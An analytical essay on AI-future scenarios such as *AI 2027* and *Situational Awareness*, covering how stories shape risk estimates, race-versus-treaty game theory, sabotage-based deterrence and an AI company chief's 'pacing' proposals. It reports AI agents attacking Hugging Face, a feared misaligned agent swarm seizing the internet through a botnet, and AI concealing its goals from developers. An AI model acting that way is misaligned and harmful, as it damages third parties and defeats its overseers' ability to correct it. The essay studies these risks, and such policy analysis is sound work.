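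Events without precedent are the hardest to picture. In 1962 Robert Kates found that managers on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the largest they needed to worry about. He concluded that people's inability to imagine a flood unlike any before it was a major obstacle to preventing damage. Superhuman AI has no precedent, so someone who puts its chance at almost nothing may have weighed the evidence, or may simply be unable to picture it. A scenario makes it easier to picture, which could help someone who had been unable to imagine it but mislead someone who had already thought it through.

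In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) model how people can overestimate or underestimate new risks. People recall experiences that seem similar, even from other parts of life, and use them to imagine the new danger. In a 2020 US survey about Covid, old people underestimated their own risk and young people overestimated theirs. People who had had more health problems were more pessimistic, even about others. An experience raises the perceived risk if it makes the danger easier to imagine, but it can also lower the perceived risk by crowding out other memories that would have raised it.

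If this applies to AI, the same essay could correct one reader and mislead another. A retired engineer who remembers decades of failed promises about AI may start with an estimate that is far too low, and someone who has watched many films about killer robots may start with one that is too high. Reading *AI 2027* would raise both estimates. An average rise of ten points across all readers doesn't measure how many ended up closer to the truth.

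Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can be useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating a probability. They also note that a more detailed forecast can be more useful to the listener even though it is less likely to be right. For example, a forecast that model weights will be stolen from a poorly defended laboratory in early 2027 is much less likely to be right than the claim that AI might cause serious problems this decade, but it is much more useful to a legislator because it identifies what to look for.

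### A test that could tell correction from inflation

To find out whether scenarios correct or inflate, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read different texts and question them beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later. Four groups would be enough to start with:

- one reads *AI 2027*
- one reads the same claims and evidence as a plain report, without characters or plot
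- one reads an equally vivid scenario in which AI progress is slow, such as a longer version of *A Bright Winter*
- one reads something unrelated

Comparing the effects of the story and the plain report would show how much the storytelling adds. The slow scenario would help show whether people respond to evidence or just to whatever they read last. If each story raises belief in its own future by 15 points, even though the two futures can't both happen, readers are mostly responding to stories.

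Researchers can also check for overestimation by adding people's estimates together. Suppose they divide the possibilities into fast progress, slow progress and everything between. Separate groups all read both stories, then each group estimates the probability of one possibility. If the average answers are 45%, 40% and 35%, they add up to 120%. The probabilities should total 100%, so at least 20 points must be overestimation, whichever outcome occurs.

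Accuracy is the most direct measure, but it takes time. Researchers could ask readers how likely they think certain events are within a year, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and new laws, and score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A reader who moves from 40% to 60% improves from 0.36 to 0.16 if the event happens, and worsens by the same amount if it doesn't. Averages over 30 or 40 questions would show whether *AI 2027* had made its readers better forecasters than the plain report did. These scores wouldn't test readers' beliefs about a takeover, for the same reason that benchmark results in 2025 couldn't. For those beliefs, researchers would have only the comparison of opposite stories and the check on the totals.

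A study of this question would need careful wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, claims that rewording a question in an earlier survey by the same institute changed people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Even if the true factor were far smaller, the wording could hide the effect of any essay. Researchers should ask the same question in two formats, for example as a percentage and as a number of futures out of 1,000, and trust only effects that appear in both.

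The test would also need far more people than the Harvard survey. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups takes about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each. Detecting an effect of 0.15, similar to the science-funding effects in *The As-If Machine*, would take about 710 people per group, or roughly 2,800 across four groups. Asking everyone beforehand would reduce that number somewhat.

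The AI Futures Project could have run a simple version of this experiment by showing a random half of *AI 2027*'s first visitors the paragraph about medians, then asking both halves when they expected superhuman AI. If only 1% of those almost one million visitors had answered, it would have had nearly 10,000 responses.

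## How similar forecasts lead to opposite policies

People who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can still disagree about what governments should do. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AGI by about the end of 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. AI Futures Project says superintelligence would also have arrived in 2030 in *AI 2040* if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. Both essays describe AI systems that do years of research in one year, and both predict that China will compete. But Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence first, while *AI 2040* recommends a deal with China to delay it by ten years.

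### The cases side by side

| Text | Kind of claim | Stated probability | Threat | Prescription | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Forecast that supports a policy | None for the whole argument | China gets superintelligence first | US government project | No AGI by the early 2030s, or superintelligence that gives no decisive military advantage |
| *AI 2027* | Best guess, not a recommendation | "Extremely small" for the exact story | Misaligned AI, or a few people in control | None stated; many readers infer a slowdown | Automated researchers that barely speed up research |
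| *AI 2040* | Recommendation, with a forecast of its effects | 5–20% that it, or something like it, happens; 72% that it avoids AI takeover if tried | The same as in *AI 2027* | Verified US–China slowdown | A deal that collapses early, or a race that ends safely |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Possible future | 10–15% | Lost jobs and bad debts | Almost none; a co-author later suggested taxing AI gains | Widespread automation without a fall in total spending |
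| *AI as Normal Technology* | Median forecast without a story | None | Accidents, misuse and concentrated power | Resilience | Strong AGI in use by about 2035 |
| The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations | Set of possible futures | None, by choice | Varies | Policies that help in several futures | A future unlike all five |

The few probabilities in the table measure different things. Van Geelen's 10% to 15% is the chance that a whole scenario happens, while Lifland's 72% is the chance of avoiding disaster if someone tries a plan that probably won't be adopted. The last column is weaker for policies than for forecasts. If the United States won a race safely, that would count against *AI 2040*'s warnings, but it wouldn't show how the deal would have turned out.

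### What decides between a race and a deal

Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to keep a lead. He wants it to be one or two years ahead so that it could spend perhaps six months on safety during the intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, however, expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead and to be unwilling to slow down alone.

The plan also needs alignment to be quick. Aschenbrenner calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but "solvable" problem. Kokotajlo, in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, says solving it will take more than three months and probably more than a year. Developers may have to stop and restart training with a different design several times, and an AI that conceals its goals gives them no failures to learn from. He isn't sure even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists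 AI that stays controllable among the conditions for the government project, and argues that research on deceptive AI has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about it.

The size of a country's lead and the time alignment takes have to be judged together. If alignment takes six months, a country that is two years ahead can finish the work before its rivals catch up, but a country that is three months ahead can't. If it takes five years, neither can, and only an agreement that also slows the rivals would provide the time. Most of the safety argument for racing therefore fails for someone who accepts all of Aschenbrenner's dates but expects a three-month lead. They might still favor racing for a different reason, which is that they prefer an unsafe American superintelligence to a Chinese one.

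Both essays propose an eventual agreement with China. Aschenbrenner would offer one from a position of strength, while *AI 2040* proposes negotiating before anyone has won the AI race. Either way, it matters whether a rival would keep its promises. Kokotajlo compares the deal he envisions to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which hundreds of officials were in constant contact while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. The alliance shows that governments can cooperate without trust, but those two governments shared an enemy that both could see, and they fell out soon after defeating it.

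In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he thinks even a deal that both sides keep could work for only a few decades at most. He warns that steady improvements in chips and algorithms could eventually let university-scale hardware train a dangerous AI, and inspectors would then have no practical way to check who was doing it.

The last disagreement is about how much to fear concentrated power at home. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to restrain whoever runs the government project. Kokotajlo points out that a president can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but could use a superintelligence to do so, because it would be as good at domestic politics as at war. Someone who takes this seriously has a reason to oppose the project even if it would win the race and its AI would obey.

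### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and ask what else follows from them. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

On those assumptions, a government about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still can. The United States could avoid this in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman think all of them fail:

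- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely when it needs so many chips and so much electricity.
- China might hold back because it expected to win, but that implies a close race with no time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar bind. If China can steal the research, it keeps up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

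They also argue that a gradual improvement wouldn't produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. The advantage requires a sudden jump, which would also give researchers the least time to develop new ways of controlling the system. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over China.

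This argument works well against Aschenbrenner because he openly claims that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Its weakest step is the one to war, because a strike on American data centres could bring nuclear retaliation, and Katzke and Futerman can reply only that a rival might hope a limited attack would not escalate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more modestly that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, which could happen without an attack on data centres.

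One of their examples shows that danger alone wouldn't stop a race. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China builds one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. A deal that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the choice. A 15% chance that racing starts an equally disastrous war would also reverse it, because the risk from racing would then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24%.

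Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each side prefers to hold back, but only if the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

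If *q* is the chance that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so it requires very little trust. But this result depends on numbers that Aschenbrenner would dispute. If holding back alone meant subjection to China and was worth −20 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 72% confident that China would hold back. If racing while China held back was worth more than 10 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice.

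So the disagreement is largely about two cells of the table, how good it is to win alone and how bad it is to be left behind. Inspections can raise *q*, and Katzke and Futerman expect them to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful while companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train their most advanced models, so *AI 2040* relies on monitoring devices to tell the difference.

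### Deterrence without a deal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects a bid for monopoly on similar grounds. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They share Aschenbrenner's view of the military stakes and even use his comparison with the conquest of the Aztecs. But they conclude that rivals would sabotage any such bid, so no government should make one.

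"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival getting close to dominance in AI could secretly degrade the rival's training runs, then hack its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. The paper argues that states are already in this position. To keep it stable, it recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside. It also recommends keeping AI chips away from terrorists and making more of them at home.

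American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, a case cited as a precedent for deterring rival AI projects. The officials decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A threat that governments hesitate to carry out may not deter anyone, especially when the warning sign is a training run that looks much like an ordinary one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits deterrence with slowing both sides instead of speeding them up, but doubts that it could stop AI progress permanently. The paper also warns of escalation, because if companies protected their projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend better security, as does Aschenbrenner, so on this argument the security measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* could make its deterrence plan more dangerous.

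*AI 2040* also relies on a threat to destroy data centres, but only as a backup to inspections. MAIM needs no signed agreement, so it is easier to start, but governments would know less about what they were deterring. Larsen lists *Superintelligence Strategy* among the proposals that nobody has worked through as a detailed scenario. To write one, its supporters would have to say which training run justifies an attack.

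A third response to the same forecast is to forbid superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the text of such a treaty. It concedes that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but argues that a race would be more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

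### When a new estimate should change the choice

Suppose a policy costs $1 billion and saves $10 billion if AGI comes early, but saves nothing otherwise. Its expected saving is $10 billion times the chance of early AGI, so it is worth adopting if that chance is above 10%. If a scenario raises a reader's estimate from 5% to 15%, she should start supporting the policy. A reader who starts at 30% should already support it, so raising her estimate to 60% doesn't change what she should do, even though the increase is three times as many percentage points.

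The smaller change helps her if 15% is the right estimate, because adopting the policy then gains 0.5 units on average. If 5% is right, adopting it loses 0.5 units on average.

More expensive policies need more confidence in early AGI. If a policy costs 4 units and saves 10 when AGI arrives early, it is worth adopting only if the chance of early AGI is above 40%, so moving from 30% to 60% changes the decision. The corrections to *AI 2027*'s timeline model made a difference of about this size. Under Lifland's time-horizon method, they cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. If a superhuman coder counts as early AGI, the corrections would rule out this policy but not the cheaper one.

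The threshold also rises if the policy might fail. If the cheap policy has only a 50% chance of working, it is worth adopting only when the chance of early AGI is at least 20%. But a policy that also saves 1.5 units when AGI comes late is worth its cost of 1 however likely early AGI is. The essays' proposals can be sorted by how likely early AGI must be for them to be worthwhile.

| Proposal | Who proposes it | If AGI doesn't come early |
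|---|---|---|
| **Depends on early AGI** | | |
| Merge the laboratories into a government project | Aschenbrenner | Hard to undo, with little gained |
| Stop all new training for a year | *AI 2040* | Delays useful inventions |
| Threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects | Hendrycks and colleagues | Risks a conflict for little benefit |
| **Partly depends on it** | | |
| Exempt gas plants from environmental review | Aschenbrenner | More electricity, but less reason to hurry |
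| **Doesn't depend on it** | | |
| Protect model weights from theft | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues | Valuable models already exist |
| Keep records of who owns AI chips | *AI 2040*; Hendrycks and colleagues | Helps to catch smugglers |
| Hire AI experts into government | Narayanan and Kapoor; Centre for Future Generations | Useful for any AI policy |
| Tax windfall gains from AI | Shah | Depends on profits and lost jobs, which don't require AGI |

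The government project and the year without training are both in the top group, although they are opposite policies. Readers who come to think early AGI is more likely will find both more worthwhile, but that gives them no reason to prefer one over the other. The choice depends on how long the lead is, how hard alignment is, how reliable a deal would be and how dangerous concentrated power is. A reader who takes only the date of AGI from *AI 2027*, and already worries most about China, could reasonably want to race.

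### A forecast without a story

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a forecast and a policy but no characters or plot. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

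He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

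Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also take in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Amodei was right but added that research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

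*AI 2027* had a far more dramatic plot and reached the US vice president, but no leading AI company is known to have answered it with a commitment like this. Much of the difference probably comes from who was writing and when. Amodei could bind his own company before asking others to follow, so a rival that matched him knew it wouldn't be alone, whereas Kokotajlo could only ask. OpenAI had also just had a public failure, which gave it a reason to accept outside scrutiny. Pressure was also building inside the companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

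In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman says that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, which suggests that the essay did not start the discussion. It may have prompted an announcement more than a decision. Anthropic may also have had commercial motives, since it had confidentially filed papers for a possible share offering and might gain from looking responsible.

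Comparing requests within the essay is more informative than comparing the essay with *AI 2027*, because the author, date and style stay the same. OpenAI quickly matched the step that a company could take alone and with little sacrifice. Altman made no equally specific promise about limits on the pace of progress, which could make a company lose its position. How much a company would have to give up seems to matter a great deal, however well someone writes about the request.

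Vividness may still matter. Amodei describes agents "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group", which is as memorable as anything in *AI 2027*. But the swarm he describes was real, so it gave readers evidence as well as an image. Readers can still get a garbled account of a real event. One of the Outlook India articles describes the attack as the work of an agent in a "joint project" between OpenAI and Hugging Face, which misrepresents the victim as a partner.

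Amodei is somewhere between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo on the premises that separate a race from a deal. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment could greatly reduce the danger, while Kokotajlo suspects that more than a year is necessary. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wants to stay ahead of China. He supports restrictions on chip exports, and Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind. His plan works if those restrictions hold China back while American companies take more care. If Chinese companies are only months behind and keep going, the United States could lose its lead by slowing down for a year, unless coordination with China, the step he considers hardest, also succeeds.

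*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. It proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but it still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast of a race can help cause one. With the harsher payoffs above, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 72% confident that China will too. Suppose the president is 80% confident and then reads a persuasive essay that says a race is inevitable. If her confidence drops to 50%, she chooses to race, China sees this and races as well, and the forecast comes true even if its author had no good evidence about China's original plans.

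A forecast can also encourage the outcome it warns against. Readers who believe *AI 2027*'s race ending have a strong reason to prevent it, while readers who believe only that China won't stop have a reason to race. The foreword expresses hope that the story won't come true, but a president may remember only the part about China.

Aschenbrenner expects China to race anyway, and if he is right, his essay changed little. But if China was undecided, the essay could have done real harm, and correctly predicting the race would do little to excuse that.

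*AI 2040* instead rejects the habit of supporting a race as the lesser evil, and prefers to argue for something good because "if enough people do likewise, it can happen." It openly hopes for a plan that becomes more likely as people come to believe in it. When the reviewer in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* asked whether an optimistic message might work better than fear, Kokotajlo denied that persuasion was the goal. His group's low odds for Plan A support his denial, since a campaigner would have kept quiet about them. Publishing those odds could also make governments less willing to try the plan.

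Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices push competitors to improve theirs. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race to superintelligence while setting a safety standard that he considers far too low.

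If companies take Amodei's advice and no swarm seizes the internet by September 2027, critics may say that he exaggerated, even if his advice prevented it. He could reduce this problem by stating what he expects if companies change nothing and what he expects if they follow his plan. Evaluators inside the companies could then record whether the companies came closer to changing nothing or to following the plan, and whether the models had become as capable as he feared.
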